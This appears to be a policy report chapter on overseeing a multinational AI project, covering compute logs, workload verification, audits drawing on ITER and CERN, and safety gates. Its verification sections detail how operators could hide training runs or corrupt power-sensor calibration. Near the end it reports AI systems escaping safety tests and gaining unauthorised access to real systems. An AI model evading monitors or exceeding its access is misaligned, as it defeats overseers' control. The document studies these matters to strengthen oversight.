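For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a US government system set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A shared project should copy the way CRITIC delivers a message to every recipient at once, but not its reliance on a single agency to relay messages. According to a 1979 account, any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could send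 it on. If the host state controlled the relay in a shared project, it could decide which warnings the other sponsors received.

### How accurate the log has to be

The project with 100 million GPU-hours a year shows how much error the sponsors can tolerate. At the speed assumed earlier for EFAI's chips, about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, the project would perform 1.44 × 10²⁶ operations a year.

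Suppose someone wants to hide a run of 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The run would take 6.9 million GPU-hours, or about 7 percent of the year's total. If it used every chip, it would last 25 days and take up most of a month's computing, so even a crude monthly report would reveal it. About 800 chips could do the same work over a full year, using 7 percent of each month's computing, and the log has to be able to reveal this slower version.

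To rule out a hidden run that uses the usual 16-bit numbers, the log has to account for a little more than 93 percent of chip time. Recent chips can run up to twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which could cut the hidden run to about 3.5 percent of the year. It is therefore safer to allow no more than 3 percent of chip time to go unexplained.

The other reason is that an operator can label every hour and still hide a run by understating how fast the declared work ran. If declared jobs really run at 40 percent of rated speed and the operator reports 37.2 percent, they appear to fill the whole year when they took only 93 percent of it, leaving 7 percent for a hidden run. In 2024, Meta reported 38 to 43 percent of rated speed for its largest Llama 3 model, so a gap of three points would look like normal variation. Inspectors who check only that the hours add up will miss this, so they also need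 an independent estimate of how long each job should have taken.

Spot checks take little extra work. An inspector picks a random chip at a random hour and checks what it is running. If hidden work takes up a fraction *f* of all chip time, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Hidden work | GPU-hours | Share of the year | Checks for a 95% chance of finding it |
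|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 6.9 million | 6.9% | 42 |
| 10²⁵ operations, at double speed | 3.5 million | 3.5% | 85 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 690,000 | 0.69% | 430 |
| 10²³ operations | 69,000 | 0.07% | About 4,300 |

Inspectors would probably expose the largest run with 42 checks a year, which is fewer than one a week. This estimate assumes that they always recognise hidden work when they check a chip doing it. If they recognise it only half the time, they need about twice as many checks. They also have to spread the checks over the year, because checks made on a single afternoon can't detect a run that starts the next morning.

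### Ways to check that an entry is true

Most research on this problem concerns treaties between rivals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide it into smaller tasks. A verifier has to confirm that declared work happened as declared and followed the rules, and rule out both undeclared work on known computers and secret computers elsewhere. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so that check roughly determines the strength of the whole system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise treats finding the chips and checking what they do as separate problems. The sponsors of a shared project already know where its chips are, which makes their job easier than a treaty inspector's.

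The sponsoring governments can use existing methods to detect later changes to the log. Software computes a short fingerprint from each entry and the fingerprint of the entry before it, then sends the result to every sponsor each day. Altering an old entry changes every fingerprint after it, so the log no longer matches the sponsors' copies. Web browsers have relied on similar logs for years to expose fraudulent website certificates. This method cannot detect an entry that was false when someone wrote it.

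Inspectors can test the entry itself by repeating part of the computation. During a run, the project saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data used between saves. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, redo them on computers they trust, and compare the results, allowing for the small differences that normally appear when chips repeat a calculation. Redoing 1 percent of a run on 10,000 chips would take 100 chips as long as the original run.

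This check is better at catching widespread falsification than small changes. If a run has 1,000 intervals and 7 percent of the entries are false, redoing ten intervals finds a false entry about half the time. If someone tampered with a single interval, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour, the chance of finding it is 1 percent. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator may be able to forge records of training that never took place, and researchers are still developing tests to catch this. Repeating declared work cannot reveal undeclared work, so the sponsors would still need to account for the computers' remaining hours.

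Chips can also help to verify the work run on them. Nvidia, Google and Huawei, among others, have built or announced chips that can run an agreed program on encrypted data without showing the data to the people operating the machine. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of these features in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test models confidentially. In principle, a chip could sign a certificate for every job, recording the code, the data and the resulting weights. A limited version of this exists, but nobody has built one that an operator cannot switch off or evade.

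Baker and colleagues doubt that today's security features would withstand attacks by a determined state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's related technologies. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure chips would cost $120 billion, or $30,000 each. At that price, replacing a shared project's 11,400 chips would cost about $340 million. A project that has not yet bought its chips is in a better position because it can require outside security testing in the contract.

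Another approach is to attach separate devices to ordinary chips. Network taps, which so far exist only as a design, would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the declared job. Sensors that measure electricity are further along. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The permitted activities were idling and inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. A program learned the electrical pattern of these activities and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When training alternated with inference, the program detected all 188 training episodes,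 with a median delay of three seconds.

Two other 2026 studies summarised by Kimpson trained their programs on examples of forbidden training. The programs were 97 and 98 percent accurate in ordinary conditions, but in the worst case detection fell to 43 percent when the operator used a disguise missing from those examples. Learning the permitted pattern instead avoids this weakness, but an operator can corrupt the recording that the program learns from. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of calibration data stopped the program from detecting one form of disguised training altogether. It raised no false alarms to alert inspectors and still caught more than 99 percent of undisguised training, so a simple test with a known example would not have revealed the fault. In a shared project, inspectors from at least two sponsors should therefore supervise the recording.

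The results are encouraging, but they come from one chip running a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 11,400 chips would produce about 1,300 false alarms an hour. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, but even if the true rate were a hundred times lower, inspectors would face about 13 an hour. They might do better to respond only when many chips raise alarms at the same time, since a large run needs many chips.

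A more basic problem is that a shared project exists to train models. Kimpson's method suits a treaty that bans training, or a hall of computers set aside for serving users. In a hall where the project openly trains models, inspectors would have to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one, and the two may draw almost the same current.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the idea to the electricity use of an entire data centre, but tests it on simulated data because real measurements were lacking. A shared project would give up little by publishing its old power records, which could help inspectors elsewhere.

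| Method | What it checks | Development by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | The chips are where the project says | Ready to use |
| Sealed log | Nobody has changed an entry | Ready to use |
| Re-running samples | A declared run produced the declared weights | Shown in research, defences against forgery incomplete |
| Security features in chips | Which code and data a chip used | On sale, but probably breakable |
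| Network taps | Traffic between chips fits the declared job | Design only |
| Electrical sensors | Chips do only the declared kind of work | Tested on individual chips, simulated for whole sites |

### What would still get through

An operator could split the hidden run into small jobs, each continuing from the weights that the previous one saved. If the project describes only runs above 10²⁴ operations in detail, eleven jobs just under that size would add up to more than 10²⁵. Baker and colleagues raise a similar problem and suggest setting the thresholds lower, perhaps at half the level that matters. Lower thresholds would make splitting more laborious but would not prevent it. It would help more if the log also recorded the starting and finishing weights of every job, however small, so that inspectors could follow a chain. The council should also cap the total time for jobs that the project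 has not described in detail at perhaps 3 percent of the year.

No such rule would stop someone from improving a finished model with very little computing. The usual method is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on a small set of chosen examples. Davidson and colleagues surveyed fine-tuning and similar techniques in 2023 and found that most of them improved a model's results on a given test by as much as a fivefold increase in training would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much computing as the original training. An extra 10²³ operations would occupy 100 chips for a month, or 0.07 percent of the project's computing for the year. This would go undetected if the logs were allowed an error of 3 percent.

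Misusing the project's existing model is probably a more tempting way to cheat than secretly training a new one. A host state that wanted a private military version, or an employee who wanted the model to favour one company, would have little reason to train a weaker system from scratch when the project's best model was already on site. Monitoring should therefore cover the model's weights as closely as the chips. The project could record every time anyone copies or loads the weights, and require two people from different sponsor states to approve each new copy. Copies should be easier to track than millions of hours of computing, because the project needs only a modest number of them and each is a very large file.

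### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes two ways of overseeing a public agency. In a "police patrol", the overseers regularly examine a sample of the agency's work, looking for violations. With "fire alarms", they give citizens and interest groups the means to complain, and investigate when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the US Congress had good reason to prefer alarms. Patrols take up legislators' time with conduct that troubles nobody and still miss whatever falls outside the sample. Alarms direct attention to real grievances, and the people who complain take on much of the work and expense.

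The argument depends on somebody noticing the harm. A farmer who loses a subsidy knows about it and whom to call, but a hidden change to a model may hurt nobody until someone uses it, possibly years later. Researchers might notice that their jobs were waiting longer for chips, but they could easily blame a 7 percent delay on something else. The project's own staff are the most likely to raise an alarm, if they are protected when they do. Baker and colleagues rate staff reporting programmes among the few methods that are nearly ready to use, but say that their value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A hidden run of 10²⁵ operations would probably need a team of engineers, while one or two could fine-tune a model, so the smaller violation is harder to catch through either chip delays or staff reports.

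Patrols are affordable at this scale. Ten resident inspectors, at an illustrative €200,000 each, would cost €2 million a year, about 1 percent of the project's computing bill at €2 a GPU-hour. Re-running 1 percent of the training would add about the same amount. Patrols also take up staff time and slow the work, which managers will mind more than the expense.

Relying on complaints costs less from day to day than active monitoring, but some complaints will be mistaken or malicious, and a complaint made after a theft cannot bring the weights back. A shared project should therefore actively monitor its chips, weights and large runs, where late discovery would do the most damage. It should rely on complaints for problems that sensors cannot measure, such as a manager pressing a team to skip a test.

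### Inspectors who work on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and normally moves them within seven years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. The inspectors walk around the plant, attend meetings and read maintenance records. An inspector in an AI project could similarly watch engineers plan a run and compare what they said with the run's log.

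The SAFE AI Act, a US proposal of late 2026, would bring this approach to private AI companies. Its three House sponsors first released an outline that included incident reporting, outside checks and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft, released in early December, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before developers deploy them, whether to customers or internally, according to Hashim and colleagues. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organisations.

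Covering use within the company is a strength because it closes the gap that Forethought's plan leaves by not defining "deploy". The timetable is weak because most of the measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for the project in the example to finish six consecutive 90-day runs. A shared project does not need to wait for legislation, because its founders can require inspectors in the first agreement and have them at work before the chips arrive.

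A shared project must also decide who employs its evaluators, a question that doesn't arise under the American draft because they would all work for one government. If each of the five sponsors sent its own evaluators, they might report separately to their own governments and compete for information. If the director hired them, the director could also decline to renew their contracts. It would probably be better for the council to employ them, pair evaluators from different countries, and send every report to all the sponsors at the same time. The evaluators would need the right to enter, without notice, any room that holds project computers. In many countries only the host state can guarantee that right, so the host agreement has to include it.

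### When monitoring exposes secrets

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states so often fail to limit weapons even when both sides would save money. An agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but the same monitoring may show a rival where and how to attack. If one side needs more monitoring to trust the agreement than the other can safely allow, there is no deal. Their main case was Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq's government feared that inspections would help its enemies.

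The argument is much weaker when partners own a project together. In arms control, the inspected state is protecting its own secrets from the inspector's government, whereas here the sponsors have all paid for the model and the training plan an inspector reads belongs to all of them. The director may still object that sponsors are learning too much, but an employee has much weaker grounds for that objection than a sovereign state does.

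Monitoring could still expose secrets. A national supercomputer may also do weapons research, and a sensor on its main power line would measure the power used by both that work and the project. The sponsors can avoid this by giving the project a separate hall and power supply, which costs more than using spare time on a shared machine. Companies that contribute chips or software will want to protect their designs. Partners may also distrust one another, since a sponsor that learned the project's methods could leave and build a model alone.

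The more general worry is theft by outsiders. Each inspector and device adds a possible route to the weights, though this risk is easy to exaggerate. If 500 employees already work with sensitive systems, ten inspectors increase the number of people with access by 2 percent, and most inspectors would never need to open the weights. Baker and colleagues worry more about the devices, because a manufacturer could hide spying equipment inside them. They recommend using simple, published designs that all parties examine, and taking apart a random sample of the devices.

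They also propose a technical way to ease the trade-off. Inspectors would run their tests on a small group of computers that both sides had secured. Models and data could go in, but only a short result, such as pass or fail, could come out. If a model's weights fill a terabyte and the computers may send out one megabyte a day, smuggling the weights out through that channel would take more than 2,700 years. The limit would protect the weights, which are the most valuable file, but it would not stop an inspector from memorising a clever training method.

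Secrecy is therefore a poor reason for an alliance like EFAI's to accept weak monitoring. A project such as MAGIC, if it included both the United States and China, would be much closer to the situation Coe and Vaynman described. Each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying, and neither would trust chips or sensors the other had made. Such a project would need secured computers and jointly examined devices from the start, and most of that equipment has yet to be built or tested against a state determined to defeat it.

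## Auditing the money and the management

Sponsors can use chip logs to see what a project did, but not to judge whether it spent its money well or whether its managers are competent. Auditors address these questions in three ways. A financial audit checks that the accounts are accurate and the spending lawful. A value-for-money audit asks whether the project could have achieved the same result sooner or for less money. A management assessment examines how managers run the organisation and make decisions. A project can pass its financial audit every year and still be badly late and badly run, as ITER has shown.

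### Who audits ITER

ITER's treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), sets up a Financial Audit Board with one person from each of the seven members. Board members serve three-year terms, renewable once. They report only to the council and may not take instructions from their own governments. They certify the annual accounts, judge whether the financial management has been sound, and may look into anything else that could affect ITER's finances.

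Every two years the council must also appoint an independent Management Assessor, who has full access to staff, books and records. The assessor reports directly to the council, so the director-general cannot edit the findings first. But the council decides what the assessor examines and could leave out its own conduct.

Both provisions cover only the central ITER Organization. Seven national bodies, called domestic agencies, buy the parts that the members contribute, so most of the spending doesn't pass through the accounts that the Financial Audit Board checks. The treaty doesn't make anyone responsible for judging whether the whole project is good value for money.

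In ITER's financial report for 2023, the Board gave reasonable assurance that the year's transactions were lawful and regular. By then ITER had abandoned its 2025 start date and had not yet announced a new one. The auditors hadn't missed anything, because a project can fall behind schedule and still keep accurate accounts.

### The 2013 assessment

In early 2013, ITER was officially due to start operating in 2019. In March, a committee of the council met in Barcelona to look for ways to keep to that schedule, according to Fusion for Energy's *Benchmarking ITER progress*. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reports that a date around 2023 was widely acknowledged to be more realistic.

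The assessor for 2013 was William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories. His team warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". It called the leadership weak and said that headquarters did not treat the domestic agencies' success as necessary to its own. Its 11 recommendations included replacing the director-general sooner, cutting the number of senior managers, drawing up a realistic schedule and, according to Fusion Power Associates, an American group that promotes fusion research, building a nuclear safety culture. The team also told the council to start acting like a board of directors.

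ITER (2013) announced in November that the council had received the results and would prepare a plan of action, but gave no findings. On 13 February 2014, according to ITER (2014), the council unanimously approved reforms responding to every recommendation, including changes to the council itself. It also restricted the report to a few senior managers and council members because, its chair Robert Iotti said, people unfamiliar with the treaty might have taken it as proof of a major failure (*Science* article copied in The Dragon's Tales' *ITER Fusion Project Gets Slammed by Review*, 2014). The *New Yorker* then obtained and published the executive summary.

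Staff speak more freely to an assessor who won't publish what they say, but confidentiality also meant that the parliaments funding ITER learned the main findings from a leak. A shared AI project could avoid this by having the assessor publish a summary on the day the council receives the full report. The summary would have to leave out details of how the project guards its weights, but it could report weak leadership without helping anyone steal them.

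The council had approved the reforms before most outsiders knew what was in the report, so the leak can't have caused that decision, though it probably made backing out harder. Reviewers had raised many of the same problems in 2011 with much less effect, and Iotti said the difference in 2014 was the council's attitude. Pressure from Washington may have helped too. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the American share, threatened to remove the $150 million requested for the following year.

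Withholding money is a crude way to enforce an audit. The head of the US ITER office said the $150 million request was itself low enough to delay the work further. A council would do better to set a deadline for each recommendation and have the next assessor report publicly on which the managers have carried out.

The leadership did change. The director of Fusion for Energy, the agency that supplies Europe's parts, resigned in November 2014. In March 2015 the ITER council appointed Bernard Bigot as director-general and endorsed an action plan, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. This was sixteen months after the council received the assessment. That would be far too slow for an AI project, whose council needs the power to appoint an acting director within days.

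### The delays that followed

Better management did not keep ITER on time. Four schedules each put the start of operations nine or ten years away. The 2006 plan set it for 2016, the 2010 plan for 2019, and the 2016 plan for 2025. In 2024 the project's managers moved it to 2034.

The latest schedule change is less drastic than the move from 2025 to 2034 suggests, because the 2025 date was for a brief test of an unfinished machine, while 2034 is when a more complete one should begin research. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the full fusion fuel, moved by only four years, from 2035 to 2039. The managers put the extra cost at about €5 billion and blamed the pandemic, the difficulty of building the first machine of its kind, and defects in major components.

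The European Commission had pointed out in 2017 that the schedule left no room for anything to go wrong, and suggested allowing up to two more years. The warning was useful, but even that delay would have moved the start only to 2027.

In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending, warned that the estimated cost of Europe's contribution to ITER had risen by €4.2 billion, or about 19 percent, to €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power*). *A Star in a Bottle*, Khatchadourian's 2014 *New Yorker* article about ITER, gave $20 billion as a conservative figure for the whole project. Prices have risen since 2014, but Europe pays for less than half of the construction.

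Assembly is now going better. ITER put the sixth of the reactor vessel's nine modules in place in July 2026, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The seventh followed on 25–26 November, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives spring or the second quarter of 2027 as the expected date for the last two. This is good evidence that the current managers can assemble large parts, but weaker evidence that the machine will start in 2034, because much of the remaining work is of other kinds.

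### Paying in parts

Governments like paying in kind because the money goes to their own companies, which learn to make advanced equipment. Paying in kind also gives the project some protection from cost overruns, because a member that promises a magnet has to deliver it even if it costs twice the estimate.

ITER credits each contribution in its own unit of account, at a value the members agreed in advance. Each member's actual spending appears only in its own books, in its own currency and under its own accounting rules, so the total cost is very hard to establish. In 2014 the US Department of Energy had two estimates for the American share, $3.9 billion and $6.5 billion. The United States has a 9.1 percent stake, so if the other members faced similar costs, the whole reactor would cost between $43 billion and $71 billion. In 2018 the department put the total at $65 billion, while ITER's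 estimate was about $22 billion. Part of the gap comes from higher American costs and different rules on what to count.

Paying in kind also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a problem. ITER's members originally assigned seven of the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the fusion reaction, to Europe and the other two to South Korea. According to *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, the manufacturers used different techniques and tolerances and had to duplicate tests and mock-ups. The ITER Organization had to fit the results together, and each change to one part forced changes to others. The arguments cost ITER tens of millions of euros. When a part doesn't fit, its maker can blame the design, headquarters can blame the maker, and an auditor in either place can inspect only part of the evidence.

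A member that supplies essential parts is also hard to replace. Russia still had a role in ITER in September 2026 despite EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026).

Governments that pay in cash often want contracts for their own companies in return. The European Space Agency has long awarded work to each country's companies roughly in proportion to what that country pays, a rule known as geographical return. CERN uses a milder version, in which a company from a country with too few CERN contracts may get the work by matching the lowest offer if its own bid was within 20 percent of it. This widens the choice of suppliers without raising the price.

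Full geographical return would be impossible for most AI projects. Suppose the five sponsors spend €1 billion, of which €600 million buys American chips. Together they would be entitled to €1 billion of work in their own countries, but only €400 million would be left to share. They would probably fight hardest over jobs and laboratories, and might split the research team between five cities to settle the argument. The sponsors should accept access to the model as their return, and choose sites and suppliers on merit.

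### What is a GPU-hour worth?

EFAI's governments also plan to contribute in kind, with time on public computers. Counting that time in GPU-hours ignores how fast each chip is. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European project that builds language models, received more than 10 million GPU-hours across the supercomputers LUMI, Leonardo, Jupiter and MareNostrum 5. Leonardo's chips, from a generation Nvidia introduced in 2020, have roughly a third of the rated training speed of Jupiter's.

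The effect on a shared project could be large. Suppose sponsor B in the five-sponsor example contributes its whole 25 percent share as 25 million hours on chips a third as fast as everyone else's. Those hours are equivalent to 8.3 million hours on the faster chips. B has then supplied a tenth of the project's total, which is equivalent to 83.3 million hours on the faster chips, but it still has a quarter of the votes.

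The value of a chip-hour also depends on where the chips are and when they are available. Ten thousand chips in one building can train a large model together, but the same number spread over four countries mostly can't, because the links between the sites are too slow. Hours reserved months ahead are worth more than hours a computer centre offers only when its other users are away. And if EFAI's allowance stays at 100 million hours a year while the leading labs expand, it will cover a shrinking share of what a frontier model needs. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the cost of developing frontier models multiplies by 3.5 each year. At that rate the cost would be 150 times higher after four years, though faster public computers would make up some of the difference.

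EFAI's founders could deal with most of this by crediting sponsors for work done instead of time promised. Each computer would run the same short training job every few months, and the result would set the value of an hour on that machine. Sponsors would get credit only after delivery, at a lower rate for hours delivered in small pieces. The auditor would need access to the usage records of every national computer centre involved. Because the centres don't work for EFAI, the founders should write this access into the statutes.

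### National auditors

National audit offices can follow money that a project's own auditors never see. The US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reviewed the American share of ITER in 2014. It found that the Department of Energy's estimates had most of the qualities of reliable ones, but that the department couldn't use them to set a firm budget, partly because they depended on an unreliable international schedule. AIP's *Report Reviews Challenges to US ITER Program* (2014) reports that five senators requested the review, including the leaders of the subcommittee that decides the department's budget.

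The European Court of Auditors checks the accounts of Fusion for Energy each year. The European Parliament also commissioned a review from the consultancy Ernst & Young, which found the agency's decision-making "cumbersome" and concluded that the agency had not been fit to operate when it became independent in 2007, according to Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013).

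These reviews were frank and mostly public, and the reviewers had no stake in ITER's reputation. But the GAO and the European Court of Auditors have no authority over factories in each other's jurisdictions. A shared AI project's founders should let the sponsors' audit offices conduct one joint value-for-money audit, with the right to follow spending into every member's agencies. Otherwise, five offices could each examine one country's computers without anyone checking whether the project needed all of them.

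### CERN and the Human Brain Project

CERN's council appoints an outside auditor for a few years at a time, usually the national audit office of a member state. Poland's audit office held the role in the mid-2010s. This arrangement gives CERN experienced public auditors, and replacing them every few years makes them less likely to grow too close to the management.

In 2001 CERN's managers told the council that the Large Hadron Collider and its experiments would cost about 850 million Swiss francs more than planned. Outside auditors had been checking the accounts all along, but the accounts recorded past spending and the problem was in the forecast. The council appointed a committee of outside experts led by Robert Aymar, who was then running the ITER design project. The committee recommended tracking costs more closely against completed work, and Aymar became CERN's director-general in 2004.

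Hoos and Irgens, board members of CAIRNE, a European network of AI laboratories, argue that CERN protects its decisions from private interests by taking only public money. But in December 2025, private donors pledged about €860 million towards CERN's proposed next collider. EFAI is much more exposed to private interests, because companies may provide most of its cash.

The Human Brain Project shows what can happen when those who run a project also supervise it. The EU launched it in 2013 to simulate the human brain on computers, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists published an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its governance, and several hundred others later signed. They were angry partly because the project's leaders had dropped research on cognition from the core programme. They threatened to boycott the project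 unless the European Commission reviewed it independently.

A mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the German research centre at Jülich, reported in March 2015 that the project's director chaired all the decision-making and management bodies. The director also sat on the boards that were supposed to give independent advice. The project replaced its three-person executive committee with a broader board and restored some of the research on cognition.

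The protest worked because the critics were prominent scientists outside the project who could judge its research programme from its published plans. A secretive AI project would have few such critics, and many of the people qualified to judge it would work for its competitors. Its sponsors therefore have more reason to bar anyone who spends the money from the bodies that review the spending.

### What to check in an AI project

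An auditor of a shared AI project would need to look at some costs that hardly arise in a physics laboratory.

| Item | What to establish | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Price for a given training speed, delivery dates, who chose the supplier | The supplier helped write the specification |
| Cloud contracts | Hours paid for and hours used, cost of leaving, who can reach the data | Reserved chips stand idle while the project pays |
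| Private partners' rights | Licences, early access to results, committee seats, sales to the project | A side agreement grants rights the council never approved |
| Salaries | Total pay, including what a home employer pays staff on loan | Low official pay leaves key staff dependent on a company or one sponsor |
| Safety and capability | Computing and staff time spent on each | Managers relabel ordinary product work as safety |

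AMD's position in EFAI shows why auditors should watch private partners. AMD is one of the lab's founding funders, and it also supplies the chips for LUMI-AI, a €387.8 million public supercomputer, according to Rißka's *LUMI AI Factory*. Lilly's *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer* (2026) reports that the machine is due in 2027 in Finland, an EFAI member. If Finland lends the lab time on it, EFAI's researchers will write software for AMD's chips, which could help AMD compete with Nvidia. The lab may benefit too, and the arrangement isn't improper, but AMD's representatives should take no part in choosing the lab's chips, and the auditor should check that they don't.

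Spending on safety is the hardest item to audit. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very capable AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received it. An auditor with access to the computing logs would have found a shortfall like that within months.

Misleading labels are harder to catch. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer, but also more useful and easier to sell. A project could report that it used 20 percent of its computing for safety when only 5 percent went to safety work with no commercial value. Managers should therefore label each large computing job as safety, capability or both before it starts, and the auditor should report the mixed category separately. The auditor also needs a researcher who can tell when a label is wrong.

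### Warning signs

At ITER, the clearest warning sign was an official date that people close to the project no longer believed. Schedules for new technology often slip for good reasons, and managers who announce a delay and explain its cause are usually doing their job. Sponsors should worry more when a date moves without explanation, or stays fixed while the tasks leading up to it fall behind.

Figures for the share of work completed can hide faults in that work. ITER's financial report for 2018 put design work for the first operation at 95.8 percent complete and manufacturing at 67.2 percent, and kept the 2025 start date. The percentages may have been accurate, but they couldn't show that some finished parts would need repair. An AI project that reports 90 percent of its training complete could mislead its sponsors in the same way if later tests uncover a serious fault.

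Another sign is a large difference between private and public accounts of how the project is going. In 2013, Madia's team found that ITER was close to drifting out of control, but ITER's annual report for that year opened by describing "very real progress".

ITER described real progress on buildings and components, but a reader would not have guessed that the council had just received a damning assessment. Reports can also be softened before the council sees them. The Human Brain Project was exposed to this risk because its director sat on the boards meant to advise on the director's work. An auditor can check for softening by comparing a report's first draft with the version that reached the council.

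Criticism from people with inside knowledge can also be a warning, even when they overstate their case. In March 2022, shortly after the French nuclear regulator halted assembly at ITER, the *Claessens Report* (2022), by ITER's former head of communications, Michel Claessens, alleged serious mismanagement there. A former employee may have a grievance, and the allegations did not prove mismanagement, but ITER announced defects in major components later that year.

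Sponsors sometimes know about a problem and keep quiet. Each may fear that its parliament will cut the budget, or that the other sponsors will blame the problem on its late deliveries. A council could make such problems harder to hide by asking each sponsor's technical delegate, separately and in writing, when they expect the project to reach its next milestone, then publishing the median estimate beside the official date. If the managers promise a tested model by June and the delegates' median estimate is the following January, the council has a reason to send in an assessor before the next scheduled review.

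## Testing the models independently and setting safety gates

Before the council votes on using a new model, it needs to know what the model can do. Chip logs and accounts don't show this, so someone has to test the model. A *safety gate* is a point that the project may not pass until it has met stated safety conditions. For example, there could be a gate just before staff begin using a new model in their own work. Gates protect the sponsors only if the council sets the conditions in advance and can trust the people who run the tests.

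### From a list of dangers to a vote

The project starts by listing the abilities that would worry its sponsors, such as breaking into defended computer networks, helping an amateur make a biological weapon, or doing AI research with little human help. Each needs a test that someone can score. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that many existing tests used tasks far easier than anything that could cause a catastrophe. A model that fails an easy test is probably harmless, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. She wants a project to develop "limit evals", more expensive tests of abilities that could do large-scale damage.

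The council should set thresholds before training begins. A 90-day run on 10,000 chips costs about €43 million at €2 a GPU-hour, and people who have just spent that much will be tempted to accept whatever score the model gets. INESIA, the French government's evaluation institute, advises testers with limited time to first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Hastings-Woodhouse would set two thresholds for each ability. Staff must report when a model reaches the lower one, and must stop at the higher one until they have added enough protection. A wide gap between the two gives the council time to act.

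A threshold also has to specify how hard the testers try. If a model breaks into a test network in 10 percent of its attempts, it has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A limit of 50 percent would stop this model if testers gave it ten attempts at each task, but not if they gave it one. The council should therefore set the number of attempts, the tools and the computing power the model may use, along with the score.

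Because a model may become dangerous before its training ends, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a gate before training starts and another after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The project would also have to pass a gate before anyone uses the model internally, and another whenever staff want to give it more access to data, computers or other systems. At each gate, a board would have to approve the next step by a supermajority.

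The council in the five-sponsor example already votes on large training runs and on internal use. A vote after pretraining seems worth adding, because later training can make a model much more capable. Voting on every request for access would be impractical, since engineers may want new permissions each week. The council could approve some types of access in advance and vote only on the rest.

Pausing at a safety gate costs less than managers may suggest. If 10,000 chips sat idle for two weeks while the council considered a result, the project would lose 3.4 million GPU-hours, worth about €7 million. In practice, the loss could be lower because the chips could run smaller jobs during the pause.

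Outside testers should repeat the most important tests without seeing the project staff's results. Some of their tasks should be new to the project's engineers, who could otherwise train the model to behave well on them. Canada's AI safety institute advises publishing as much as possible about test methods but withholding sensitive test material, partly to keep it out of training data.

The technical team then submits a *safety case*, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the idea from industries such as nuclear power, where American regulators expect a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) describes the main arguments an AI developer could make. The simplest is that the model can't cause a catastrophe.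 Once it can, the developer has to argue that outside controls would stop it or that the model is trustworthy, and both are much harder to support with tests.

A project near the frontier probably can't rely on the simple argument for long. In their joint call of September 2026, the 21 countries and the European Commission wrote that capable AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems (reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release and for outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. Among EFAI's founders, Finland, Germany and the Commission signed the call, but France did not.

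Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that a project requiring one will probably have to pause. Sponsors should understand this before they commit money, because otherwise the first long pause will look like mismanagement.

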